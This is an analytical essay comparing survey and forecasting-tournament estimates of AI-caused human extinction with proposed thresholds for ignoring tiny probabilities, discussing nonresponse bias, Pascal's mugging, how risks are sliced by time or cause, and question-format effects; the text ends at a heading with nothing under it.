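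In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 adults in Britain to list the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. The question didn't mention AI. After weighting the sample to match the population, Rethink Priorities estimated that 9% of British adults would name AI. Climate change came first with 58%, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction with 42% and pandemics with 37%. Asteroids and other cosmic events were at 25%.

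The other 91% could still think the risk from AI is well above zero. There were only three spaces, so someone who listed climate change, nuclear war and pandemics might also give AI a 10% chance. When YouGov offered a list of threats in 2023 and let people pick up to three, 17% chose AI. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may find the idea plausible once someone raises it, or may think of it themselves but worry about looking silly.

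### Who doesn't answer?

All these shares leave out people who declined to take part. In 2023, AI Impacts reached 18,459 working email addresses and received answers from 15%, compared with a response rate of 17% in 2022.

Nonresponse could greatly distort the share of zeros. In 2022, 25% of respondents answered zero. The true share among all the researchers contacted would be about 4% if none of the nonrespondents would have answered zero, and 87% if all of them would have. Neither extreme is believable, but if nonrespondents were twice as likely as respondents to answer zero, the true share would still be about 46%.

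Some researchers do decline these surveys because of their views. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective, and he objected to having to assume that machines will eventually outperform people at everything. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because he thought the survey encouraged baseless speculation about extinction. Some critics distrust AI Impacts because it has received money from funders linked to effective altruism.

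Others don't respond for more ordinary reasons. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspected that surveys like this attract junior people, who get less email. She was partly right. Grace and colleagues found that researchers with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as the average person they contacted. But the highly cited researchers who did respond held similar views to the rest. Of these, 59% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 57.8% of all respondents.

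To keep opinions from affecting who took part, AI Impacts described the subject in its invitation only as "the future of AI progress" and paid respondents $50. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few of them can have quit when they saw the questions about extinction. Another 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything. They could see only the first three pages, and extinction came up on the third.

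AI Impacts reports that the median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5% among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. This is the best evidence that the overall 5% median wasn't produced by people who take surveys because they are afraid of AI. It is less reassuring about people like Dietterich, who have thought about the question and refuse to answer it. In 2024, AI Impacts asked those who declined what their reasons were. Only 12 replied, and two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research. Grace thinks such people are probably too few to matter much.

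She may well be right about the median. The number of zeros is harder to defend, because the researchers most likely to answer zero include people who think the question isn't worth asking, and they may not have responded. The XPT is probably missing such people too, since someone who considers extinction from AI absurd has little reason to spend four months arguing about it.

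## How many orders of magnitude separate the estimates from the cutoffs?

The XPT superforecasters' median estimate for human extinction from AI by 2100 is 0.38%, which is 38 times Buffon's cutoff of 1 in 10,000 and 7.6 trillion times Monton's cutoff of 5 × 10^-16. The only proposed cutoff above that estimate is the forum author's 5% for unsupported guesses. The lowest individual estimates are below one in a million but far above Monton's cutoff.

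The table gives the distance of each estimate from each cutoff in orders of magnitude, with negative numbers for estimates below the cutoff.

| Estimate | 5% | Buffon, 1 in 10,000 | Condorcet, 1 in 144,768 | Borel, 1 in 1 million | Monton, 5 × 10^-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters' median, extinction by 2100: 0.38% | −1.12 | 1.58 | 2.74 | 3.58 | 12.88 |
| Sceptics' median, existential catastrophe by 2100: 0.12% | −1.62 | 1.08 | 2.24 | 3.08 | 12.38 |
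| Noah Smith in 2025, extinction, no date: 0.1% | −1.70 | 1.00 | 2.16 | 3.00 | 12.30 |
| LEAP experts' median, AI catastrophe by 2030 if progress is slow: 0.08% | −1.80 | 0.90 | 2.06 | 2.90 | 12.20 |
| XPT superforecasters' median, extinction by 2030: 0.0001% | −4.70 | −2.00 | −0.84 | 0 | 9.30 |
| Thorstad, existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070: 0.00002% | −5.40 | −2.70 | −1.54 | −0.70 | 8.60 |
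| Lowest non-zero XPT forecast, extinction by 2100: 10^-11 | −9.70 | −7.00 | −5.84 | −5.00 | 4.30 |

Replacing Monton's cutoff with either of Borel's other two would not change any verdict in the last column. Borel's cutoff for the whole Earth, 10^-15, is twice Monton's, so it would lower each distance in that column by 0.30 orders of magnitude. His cosmic cutoff, 10^-50, would raise each distance by 34.7 orders of magnitude.

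### Three rows worked out

The logarithm of the superforecasters' 0.38% is −2.42. Subtracting the logarithms of four of the cutoffs gives:

- **5%:** −2.42 − (−1.30) = −1.12
- **Buffon:** −2.42 − (−4.00) = 1.58
- **One in a million:** −2.42 − (−6.00) = 3.58
- **Monton:** −2.42 − (−15.30) = 12.88

Raising ten to the power of a distance turns it back into a ratio. For example, 10^1.58 is 38, and 10^-1.12 is about one thirteenth.

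Thorstad's estimate of 2 × 10^-7 is 2.70 orders of magnitude below Buffon's cutoff (500 times smaller), 0.70 below the one-in-a-million cutoff (5 times smaller) and 8.60 above Monton's (400 million times larger). The one-in-a-million comparison is sensitive to Thorstad's answers on the first two of Carlsmith's premises. If both premises were certain, Thorstad's other answers would imply a risk of about 1 in 680,000, which is 0.17 orders of magnitude above that cutoff.

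The lowest non-zero XPT forecast, 10^-11, is 5 orders of magnitude below one in a million. It is 20,000 times Monton's cutoff, or 4.30 orders of magnitude above it. For comparison, Kosonen cites a 1 in 150 million chance that an asteroid at least 10 km wide will hit the Earth in the next 100 years, and at least a 1% chance that such an impact would kill everyone. Multiplying these gives a risk of extinction by asteroid of about 1 in 15 billion, nearly seven times the forecaster's figure for AI.

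### Group medians and individual answers

Both medians for 2100 in the table are above every cutoff except 5%. The same is true of the median for a more optimistic group within the XPT, the fifth of superforecasters (16 people) who were best at predicting other people's forecasts. Hadshar reports that their median for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088%, which is less than a quarter of the figure for all superforecasters but 0.94 orders of magnitude above Buffon's cutoff.

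In *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen reaches a similar conclusion from much higher estimates, including the philosopher Toby Ord's 1 in 10 existential risk from AI over the next century. The sceptics' 0.12% would also support the conclusion, because it is above all three cutoffs Kosonen discusses (Buffon's, Condorcet's and Monton's).

The 5% cutoff gives a different answer, since it excludes even some fairly worried forecasters. The XPT's AI experts put extinction by 2100 at 3%, which is 0.22 orders of magnitude below the cutoff. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters put extinction by 2200 at 3% even if AGI arrives by 2070. The LEAP experts' overall estimate for an AI catastrophe by 2100 is 5%, exactly at the cutoff. But this cutoff is only for unsupported guesses, so anyone who applies it to these forecasts must first decide that they are unsupported.

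Some of the disagreement may come from people using "very small probability" to mean different things. According to Issawiki's *Pascal's mugging and AI safety*, a standard reply to people who compare AI safety with Pascal's mugging is that some of them call 1% very small, while the mugging involves astronomically small probabilities. The estimates in the table alone differ by up to 8.6 orders of magnitude.

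Thorstad's estimate and the lowest XPT forecast both fall between one in a million and 10^-15, a range in which nobody has proposed a cutoff. People who accept either number will ignore the risk if they follow Buffon, Condorcet or Borel's human scale, and consider it if they follow Monton. With a cutoff of one in a billion, they would consider the risk if they accepted Thorstad's estimate, which is 2.30 orders of magnitude above the cutoff, and ignore it if they accepted the lowest forecast, which is 2 orders of magnitude below.

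Hadshar lists an estimate by Fodor of 0.0005% by 2120. It falls between two of the older cutoffs, 0.14 orders of magnitude below Condorcet's and 0.70 above one in a million.

Only the exact zeros, which have no row in the table, are below every cutoff.

### Would slightly different numbers change the result?

The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on Pascal's mugging points out that a critic can always ask why a cutoff isn't one order of magnitude higher or lower. For most of the table, it wouldn't matter. Only four of the 35 distances are smaller than one order of magnitude:

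- the LEAP experts' 0.08% and Buffon's cutoff (0.90)
- the superforecasters' 2030 median and Condorcet's cutoff (−0.84)
- the same median and one in a million (0)
- Thorstad's estimate and one in a million (−0.70)

Smith's estimate of 0.1% is exactly one order of magnitude above Buffon's cutoff, so raising that cutoff tenfold would make the two equal. A tenfold change would not affect any result for Monton's cutoff.

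Ordinary changes of mind shift the estimates even less. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the median sceptic in the 2023 adversarial collaboration spent 80 hours on the project over eight weeks. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, or 0.08 orders of magnitude.

### How the date changes the verdict

The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by 2030 is exactly one in a million, so whether a one-in-a-million cutoff excludes it depends on how the cutoff treats probabilities equal to it. Borel said that a person can neglect probabilities of 10^-6 or less, which would include this estimate. Kosonen's version of naive discounting ignores only probabilities below the threshold, so the risk would still count if the threshold were one in a million, though Kosonen notes that a threshold could be defined either way.

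The tie disappears in the forecasts for 2050. The superforecasters' median is 300 times higher for 2050 than for 2030, rising from 2 orders of magnitude below Buffon's cutoff to 0.48 orders of magnitude above it. The median of the 16 best predictors of other people's forecasts passes Buffon's cutoff only for a date after 2050. For 2050 it is 0.002%, which is 0.70 orders of magnitude below Buffon's cutoff but already above Condorcet's.

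The date also changes how AI compares with other threats. For 2030, the superforecasters thought extinction from AI less likely than extinction from nuclear war (0.001%) or from natural causes other than disease (0.0004%). A person with a cutoff of two in a million would therefore have ignored AI but considered natural causes such as asteroids and volcanoes. For 2100, they put extinction from those natural causes at 0.0043% and thought extinction from AI 88 times as likely. A person using Buffon's cutoff would then consider AI and nuclear war but ignore the natural causes.

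The XPT's AI experts gave a much higher median for 2030, 0.02%, which is twice Buffon's cutoff. They also expected AGI sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the experts gave a 9% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while the superforecasters gave 1%.

According to a comment on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the highest superforecaster estimate for 2030 was 10%, which is 5 orders of magnitude above the median and twice the 5% cutoff. The median equals the one-in-a-million cutoff, but this is a weak reason to ignore the risk because any upward revision would put the median above the cutoff. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress on questions with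 known answers by mid-2025.

### Why the rows are not a ranking

The estimates in a column do not rank forecasters from most to least worried, because they do not all measure the same outcome. The LEAP experts' 0.08% is 800 times the XPT superforecasters' median for the same year, a difference of 2.90 orders of magnitude. But the LEAP figure is for the death of more than a tenth of humanity, and the XPT figure is for extinction. The XPT superforecasters put a catastrophe of LEAP's size by 2030 at 0.01%, so the choice of outcome accounts for 2 of those 2.90 orders of magnitude. The other 0.90 reflects different people, a different survey date and LEAP's assumption of slow AI progress.

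That assumption, which the Forecasting Research Institute asked the experts to make, also puts the LEAP row below their overall estimate for 2030. The overall estimate was 0.3%, which is 1.48 orders of magnitude above Buffon's cutoff, compared with 0.90 for the LEAP row.

Thorstad's estimate is also lower than an estimate of total AI risk would be, because it excludes people who deliberately use AI to kill. Someone could accept his 1 in 5 million and still think the total risk is well above one in a million.

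### Being above a cutoff doesn't make a risk a priority

A risk above the cutoff counts in the expected-value calculation, but reducing it may still have less expected value than another option. Kosonen gives the figures for an example, most of them from Greaves and MacAskill. Suppose that AI has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction within 100 years, and that spending $1 billion on AI safety would reduce that chance by a hundredth, or 1 in 100,000 in absolute terms. With 8 billion people alive, this saves 80,000 lives in expectation.

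Mosquito nets that prevent malaria save a life for a little over $4,000. If the cost per life stayed the same on a much larger scale, $1 billion would save nearly 250,000 lives, about three times as many.

If the risk is 0.38%, as the superforecasters estimate, reducing it by one hundredth would save 304,000 lives, and AI safety would instead be the better use of the money. The two options are equally good when the risk is about 0.31%. The sceptics' 0.12% and the superforecasters' 0.38% are both more than 1,000 times a cutoff of one in a million, but they lead to different choices about how to spend the billion dollars.

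Someone who accepts Thorstad's estimate and Monton's cutoff would not ignore the risk, but the same billion dollars would save only 16 lives in expectation. Kosonen calculates that 12 trillion more people would live if humanity lasted another 87,000 years with a steady population of 11 billion. Including these future people, the spending would save about 24,000 lives, still far fewer than the nets would. With the original 0.1% risk, it would save 120 million.

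All these results depend on the assumption that $1 billion removes a hundredth of the risk. Hadshar notes that the size of the risk doesn't matter if nothing can reduce it. Current spending matters too, since the first projects in a neglected field may achieve more than later ones.

When the XPT's organisers asked participants how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters did so even though they thought nuclear war was almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. When they had to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these risks, their final answers put nuclear war first and AI second. Hadshar suggests that they thought AI was underfunded at the time but should still receive less than nuclear risk in total.

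Many of the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration also found their own forecasts worryingly high. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity as they would to a 25% chance. That makes sense only for precautions cheap enough to be worth taking at 1%, because a precaution that removes the same share of the risk saves 25 times as many lives in expectation when the risk is 25%.

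## Does the period, or the person acting, change the result?

Both the period and the person acting can change the result. The superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 is well above Buffon's cutoff of 1 in 10,000. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, that risk is about half the cutoff in any one year. The chance that one person's work prevents extinction is far smaller than the chance of extinction itself.

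### The same risk by the year, the day and the second

The formula that turns a forecast for 2100 into an annual risk also works for shorter periods. If we divide the 78 years into n equal periods, the risk in each is 1 − (1 − 0.0038)^(1/n), which is almost exactly 0.0038 divided by n. The last column of the table lists the cutoffs that the risk first falls below at each period length.

| Length of slice | Risk | Odds | Newly below |
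|---|---|---|---|
| 78 years | 3.8 × 10^-3 | 1 in 263 | The 5% cutoff |
| 1 year | 4.9 × 10^-5 | 1 in 20,500 | Buffon |
| 1 month | 4.1 × 10^-6 | 1 in 246,000 | Daniel Bernoulli, Condorcet |
| 1 week | 9.4 × 10^-7 | 1 in 1.07 million | Borel, human scale |
| 1 day | 1.3 × 10^-7 | 1 in 7.5 million | None |
| 1 minute | 9.3 × 10^-11 | 1 in 10.8 billion | None |
| 1 second | 1.5 × 10^-12 | 1 in 650 billion | None |
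| 0.32 milliseconds | 4.95 × 10^-16 | 1 in 2.02 quadrillion | Borel, terrestrial scale; Monton |

The number of slices needed to bring an estimate down to a cutoff is the estimate divided by the cutoff. For the 0.38% estimate, Buffon's cutoff takes 38 slices of about two years each, one in a million takes 3,800 slices of seven and a half days, and Monton's takes 7.6 trillion slices of a third of a millisecond. People often state risks per year, so someone using Buffon's cutoff could ignore this risk without meaning to. That wouldn't happen with Monton's cutoff, because nobody plans over such short periods.

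The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on Pascal's mugging makes the same point with a larger risk. An existential risk of 1 in 100 per century is also a risk of 1 in 5.2 billion per minute. If someone's cutoff lies between those two numbers, whether they ignore the risk depends on which period they use.

The superforecasters' medians for 2030, 2050 and 2100 imply an annual risk that rises from about 1.3 × 10^-7 before 2030 to 1.5 × 10^-5 between 2030 and 2050, and 7 × 10^-5 for the rest of the century. These rates are approximate because they come from subtracting one median from another. All three are below Buffon's cutoff, so a person who applied it to one year at a time would ignore the risk every year.

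### Cutoffs that began as daily risks

Buffon and Borel both started from a person's risk of death in a single day, so it might seem fairer to compare their cutoffs with the daily risk of extinction. That risk, 1.3 × 10^-7, is about 750 times smaller than Buffon's cutoff and 7.5 times smaller than Borel's one in a million.

But a daily limit lets a lot of risk build up. A steady risk of 1 in 10,000 a day comes to 94% over 78 years, and even one in a million a day comes to 2.8%. Someone who used Buffon's number as a daily limit could therefore ignore extinction that was almost certain to happen this century. Buffon also applied his number to lottery tickets, which have no duration, so he seems to have meant it as a limit on the probability of an outcome, whatever the period.

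### Dividing the risk by cause

People can divide a risk by cause as well as by time. Suppose AI could cause extinction in 50 equally likely ways, such as an engineered pandemic or a war between automated armies, and only one can happen first. Each then has a probability of 0.0076%, below Buffon's cutoff. Dividing each by year as well gives 3,900 possibilities of about 9.7 × 10^-7 each, just under one in a million. Getting below Monton's cutoff by cause alone would take more than 7.6 trillion equally likely causes.

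Real causes wouldn't be equally likely, so a cutoff would remove part of the risk. If one cause accounted for half of a 0.38% risk and 49 others shared the rest equally, a person using Buffon's cutoff would count only the largest cause and treat the total risk as 0.19%.

Barrington uses a story about two military commanders, Boris and Doris, to show how much can depend on the way possible outcomes are grouped. Each wants to test a missile, has an absolute duty not to kill civilians, and ignores any possibility with a probability below 0.3%. Each missile has a 0.4% chance of going astray. Boris's would hit a building with 100 people inside, so he can't ignore the danger and must not fire. Doris's would hit one of two buildings, one with 99 people and the other with 101. The chance of hitting each is 0.2%, which is below the cutoff, so Doris may fire. Yet her missile is as likely as Boris's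 to kill people, and would kill the same number on average. With enough buildings, Doris could ignore the danger even if her missile were almost certain to go astray.

### Fixing the grouping

The obvious fix is to lower the cutoff when there are more possibilities. Barrington tests this on a third commander, Morris, whose missile has slightly less than a 0.3% chance of going astray. That is below the cutoff, so he may fire. Suppose Morris will also win one of 1,000 different prizes if the test succeeds. Each prize has a probability of about 0.1%, so under the old cutoff he would have to ignore every possible outcome. If the cutoff is low enough for him to consider the prizes, he must also consider the chance of killing civilians. He then must not fire, so adding a reward for success has made a permitted test forbidden.

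Another repair is to find the right way of grouping outcomes and keep to it. Kosonen considers treating two outcomes as different only if a person prefers one to the other. That works well for many choices, but most people would prefer humanity to die out a day later. Extinction on each date would then be a separate outcome with its own small probability, so a person could ignore the risk even if extinction was very likely overall. Kosonen calls this absurd, and argues that no acceptable grouping would imply that people should ignore a total existential risk of 1 in 6, Toby Ord's estimate for the next century.

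This test rules out bad groupings but doesn't identify one correct grouping. In practice, a sensible period is the time over which a decision has effects. A safety law that lasts for decades changes the risk for decades, so the people voting on it have little reason to consider only one day's share of that risk. Choosing the period still takes judgement, since nobody knows how long a law will last or how long its effects will continue after it ends.

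### Discounting the ends of the distribution

Tail discounting ranks outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the improbable extremes, so its result doesn't depend on how outcomes are grouped. Splitting extinction by date or cause doesn't make it negligible, because the pieces keep their places in the ranking and their probabilities still add up. The 0.38% therefore stays above Buffon's cutoff, however short the periods it is divided into.

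The method can also count a risk whose total probability is below the cutoff. Kosonen points out that some futures are worse than extinction, such as those in which people and animals suffer on a large scale for a long time. Suppose someone puts the probability of extinction at 1 in 5 million and that of a worse future at 1 in 1,000. With a cutoff of 1 in a million, extinction is not in the bottom tail, because the probability of a future at least as bad as extinction is more than 1 in 1,000. If better futures are also likely enough, extinction counts in full.

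Kosonen acknowledges that some people will see this as a fault, because they wanted a rule for ignoring improbable events and tail discounting ignores only the extremes. Tail discounting also faces the dilemma in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, which uses it as an example.

### Is one reasonable description enough?

Gregory Lewis argued that nobody should dismiss a risk as Pascal's mugging if it reaches one in a million on at least one reasonable way of dividing it up. For example, he estimates that crossing a road once without looking carries about an 8 in a million risk of serious injury. For someone who does this once a day for 80 years, the risk adds up to about one in five.

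Under this proviso, nobody can dismiss a risk by dividing it into smaller parts. The superforecasters' 0.38% still counts because "extinction from AI by 2100" is a reasonable description, even though the risk per day is below one in a million.

The proviso also lets people combine slices. The result then depends on what counts as "reasonable", since almost any steady risk will reach one in a million eventually. Thorstad's estimate of 1 in 5 million covered about half a century. At a constant rate, the risk would reach one in a million after roughly 245 years, and people could disagree about whether that period is reasonable. The XPT's lowest non-zero forecast, 10^-11, would take about 7.8 million years. Kosonen gives the average lifespan of hominin species as around one million years, so it's hard to see how any reasonable description could bring that forecast up to the threshold.

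### The chance that one person makes a difference

The probability discussed so far is the chance that extinction happens. Some philosophers would instead apply a cutoff to the chance that an action prevents it.

*In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett 2024) gives a case that favours this view. A donor can save 1,000 lives for certain or fund speculative research that has a 10^-18 chance of creating 10^27 happy lives. Under tail discounting, the donor should ignore the tiny chance and save the 1,000. But suppose there is also a 1% chance that the 10^27 lives will exist whatever the donor does. An outcome that good is then no longer in the tail, so the extra 10^-18 chance counts and the donor should fund the research. Barrett finds this odd, because the research is still almost certain to achieve nothing. He prefers to compare each action with what would happen without it, and to ignore tiny chances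 of making an enormous difference.

Thornley's *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (April 2026) makes a similar argument about AI, where "p(doom)" is the probability of an AI catastrophe. In its thought experiment, God will flip a coin and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger offers to make it land heads in return for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but that is no reason to hand over your wallet, because the stranger is almost certainly lying. In the same way, a high probability of an AI catastrophe doesn't show that any one person can do much about it.

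Thornley nevertheless thinks individuals have a good enough chance of helping to prevent a catastrophe, because the outcome is still open and most people are at most about four introductions away from a president or the head of an AI company. These are reasons to think the chance is higher than the stranger's, but they don't give a number to compare with a cutoff.

Kosonen gives numbers for a donation of $10,000. On the assumptions behind the comparison with mosquito nets, giving it to AI safety would reduce the risk of a catastrophe by 1 in 10 billion. Giving it to pandemic prevention would reduce the risk of extinction by 1 in 50 trillion, and giving it to asteroid detection would do so by 1 in 33,000 trillion. All three reductions are far below one in a million, but only the one for asteroids is below Monton's cutoff.

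The same arithmetic works for people who give their time. As an illustration, suppose that a programme removes a thousandth of a 0.38% risk and that 10,000 people share the work equally:

0.0038 × 0.001 ÷ 10,000 = 3.8 × 10^-10

Each person accounts for a reduction of 3.8 × 10^-10, or about 1 in 2.6 billion. That is 3.4 orders of magnitude below one in a million and 5.9 orders of magnitude above Monton's cutoff. The programme would need 7.6 billion workers, nearly everyone alive, for each person's share to fall to Monton's cutoff.

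A person's chance of making a difference can be higher or lower than an equal share. If losing any one of its 10,000 workers would make the programme fail, each worker makes the whole difference of 3.8 × 10^-6. If the programme could easily replace a worker who left, that worker's effect is close to zero.

### Whose decision is it?

The argument for looking at one person's effect is that people can choose only their own actions, and money they spend on a risk they can't change could have helped someone for certain.

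The argument against ignoring small individual chances is that a group of people who all do so may fail to prevent a disaster they could easily have prevented. Kosonen imagines an asteroid that will almost certainly hit the Earth. Many defence systems could each try to stop it at a small cost. Each has a tiny chance of success, but together they would probably succeed. If every operator ignores that tiny chance, nobody tries and the asteroid hits. A commenter on Thornley's post makes the same point about AI, arguing that 10,000 altruists would rather live in a world where they all worked on the problem and lowered the risk than in one where each decided their own part was too small to matter.

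Kosonen suggests that people should take account of what others are doing and ask whether the group has a non-negligible chance of making a difference. This wouldn't bring back Pascal's mugging. The mugger either has magic powers or he doesn't, so the chance that anyone benefits stays tiny however many people pay him. But what one person ought to do would then depend on how many others face the same choice, including distant strangers. The approach also requires deciding who belongs to the group.

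Another commenter on Thornley's post thinks that people who cite a high p(doom) are usually discussing what society or the US government should do, and only sometimes what one person should do with a career. The answer can differ between the two even when everyone agrees on the risk. In the illustration, a legislature deciding whether to fund the programme would be considering a risk reduction of 3.8 × 10^-6, and a person deciding whether to work on it, one of 3.8 × 10^-10. If the cutoff is one in a million and applies to the difference an action makes, the legislature should count the benefit, but each of the 10,000 workers should ignore it.

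## How far can the smallest numbers be trusted?

In a public survey that ran alongside the XPT, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 2%. When the organisers asked the same sample the question in a different form, the median was 1 in 30 million. The first figure is 200 times Buffon's cutoff of 1 in 10,000, and the second is 30 times smaller than one in a million.

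A tiny estimate may depend more on the wording of the question than on what the person giving it believes. Even if the person believes it, it is unclear whether anyone knows enough about a future technology to be that sure.

### One sample, two answers

The sample was 912 college graduates. They came largely from Britain and the United States, according to a post Williams co-wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute.

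Respondents first answered in percentages. The institute then asked the same sample to answer in odds, by filling in the X in "1 in X". Before giving odds, people saw ten examples of events and their probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person being killed by lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000), and a newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million).

| Median estimate of extinction by 2100 | In percentages | In odds, with examples | Fall in orders of magnitude |
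|---|---|---|---|
| From AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 5.78 |
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 5.88 |

The lower figure for AI is about 3,000 times smaller than Buffon's cutoff, 200 times smaller than Condorcet's and 30 times smaller than one in a million, but about 70 million times larger than Monton's. The 2% answer is above all four cutoffs.

The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so we can't tell how much of the fall came from each. One commenter suggested a cleaner test, in which one group would answer in percentages after seeing rare events (0.0003% for lightning) and another would answer in odds after seeing common ones (1 in 6 for a die roll). The order may matter too, because someone who answers 2% and then reads about lightning strikes may take the example as a hint that the first answer was too high.

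Part of the fall seems to come from the examples. Karger told 80,000 Hours that the institute later repeated the exercise without the rarest events, and that several people chose the lowest number left on the list. They may have been very bad at judging small probabilities, or they may have chosen the lowest number to say that the risk is very low. In the second case, 1 in 30 million is more an expression of that view than an estimate, and its distance from a cutoff depends mostly on which examples the institute picked.

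Estimates given as percentages aren't obviously closer to what people really believe. Most percentages in daily life are between 1 and 99, so 1% or 2% may seem the natural way to write "very unlikely". Karger mentioned that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, told an interviewer she had to be an optimist about extinction from AI and put the chance at about 15%.

Asking people about a very unlikely event may also raise their estimates of its probability. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the institute explains that people usually treat such events as impossible, but give them too much weight once asked about them.

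Examples can also raise an estimate. Karger asked his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, which was at least 14 times higher and much closer to the true figure of around 1 in 50,000. This is only one guess, but it shows that a very small estimate can be too low.

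### Would forecasters shift too?

When Karger gave the interview in September 2024, the institute had not yet tried the odds format on superforecasters or experts. One of its employees, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on both groups, because most of the experts already had views about the risk and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A critic replied that the fall was six orders of magnitude, so even a much smaller effect could still matter.

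How much this effect matters depends on the cutoff. Measured in orders of magnitude, an effect slightly more than a quarter as large as the public's would lower the superforecasters' 0.38% to Buffon's cutoff, and one about 60% as large would lower it to one in a million. Reaching Monton's cutoff would require an effect more than twice as large as the public's.

Some evidence supports taking the superforecasters' percentages literally. At least half of them entered 0.0001% or less for extinction by 2030. They could have entered numbers that small for 2100 too, but most chose much higher ones.

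The AI researchers who answer large surveys may have less practice with such numbers. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace still doubts that their 5% stands for something minuscule. Many respondents gave 10% or 50%, which are hard to read as failed attempts at a tiny number. She also argues that if examples of rare events permanently lowered everyone's estimates, people who had thought about AI risk for longer would give lower numbers, because they would have come across such examples. In her surveys, they gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. As of October 2025, she knew of only one observation of the odds effect, and she pointed out that even if the effect were common, that wouldn't show that the lower answers are more reliable.

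A critic replied that most of these respondents are guessing, and that people find it hard to abandon a percentage once they have given it. That could explain why their estimates don't fall when they think about the subject for longer.

Questions with known answers would allow a better test, because researchers could check which format produces the more accurate forecasts. Karger suggested asking about deaths from lightning or falling fridges. Pavel Atanasov, one of his collaborators, was already leading a large experiment on small and medium probabilities. Results from the first few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking work better than others, though Karger wasn't sure this would hold up. A year later, the institute still listed methods for improving low-probability forecasts as upcoming work.

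Good forecasters can make useful distinctions between fairly small probabilities. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum quotes Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist who studied the precision of forecasts, as saying that precision helped forecasters most when they described very small probabilities. But his example is the difference between 5% and 2%. To check whether someone's one-in-a-million forecasts are accurate, we would need millions of them.

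Some extremely low answers may be mistakes. In *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024) reanalysed the original experiments behind the finding that people judge an outcome less likely after they see the separate probability of each route to it. A small group of people with extremely low answers had produced much of the effect, which the researchers attributed to people misreading the probabilities they saw. A minority also gave the smallest numbers in the XPT, but those participants had months to notice a mistake.

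### Answers that must add up to 100%

Respondents to the AI Impacts question divide 100% among five outcomes, which can distort a small probability in either direction. Some may round it down to zero, while others with no real opinion may divide the total evenly and give extremely bad outcomes 20%.

The 2023 results don't suggest that the question format has a large effect on high answers. In the researchers' comparison, quoted by IFLScience, 38% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance when their answers had to add up to 100%. When asked directly about extinction or severe disempowerment, between 41.2% and 51.4% gave more than 10%, depending on the wording. The outcomes aren't quite the same, which may explain some of the gap. The comparison also doesn't cover answers close to zero, where rounding would matter most.

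LEAP has used a similar format for a question about AI progress, in which respondents have to choose between descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. Bouchard (2025) criticises this framing in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. The institute reported that the average expert gave slow progress a 28% chance and rapid progress 23%. Experts who thought there was some chance that none of the descriptions would fit still had to assign that probability to the three options, so these percentages may be too high.

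### What researchers mention without a prompt

A survey can also avoid probabilities. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object that asking AI researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are. Their team at University College London instead asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

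Of the 3,718 answers, 3.4% mentioned existential risk and 4.0% mentioned alignment and control, meaning whether AI will act in line with human values and stay under human control. The team could assign an answer to up to three categories, so between 4.0% and 7.4% of answers belonged to at least one of these two. Malicious use was the most common concern at 10.6%, followed by misuse at 9.9% and misinformation at 8.8%. Only 1.4% replied that nothing worried them.

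This survey's findings are consistent with AI Impacts' median of 5% for extremely bad outcomes, since someone can put extinction at 5% and still worry more about propaganda, which is already here. The findings don't show whether anyone's estimate falls above or below a cutoff. They suggest that few researchers think much about extinction until someone brings it up, so direct questions may lead them to give it more weight than usual.

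Among researchers who thought AGI was inevitable, 5% were most worried about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't.

Grace criticises the UCL survey for its response rate, which she puts at 4%, compared with 15% for her own 2023 survey. The two figures count different things, because the 15% includes everyone who answered any question. The UCL team invited 99,516 people, of whom 7,595 started the survey and 5,318 finished it. If only people who finished are counted, the rates are 5.3% for the UCL survey and 14% for Grace's, which is still a large difference. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that their respondents probably weren't perfectly representative. Tech Brew (2025) adds that the respondents answered in summer 2024, before reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, came out.

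### When the argument itself may be wrong

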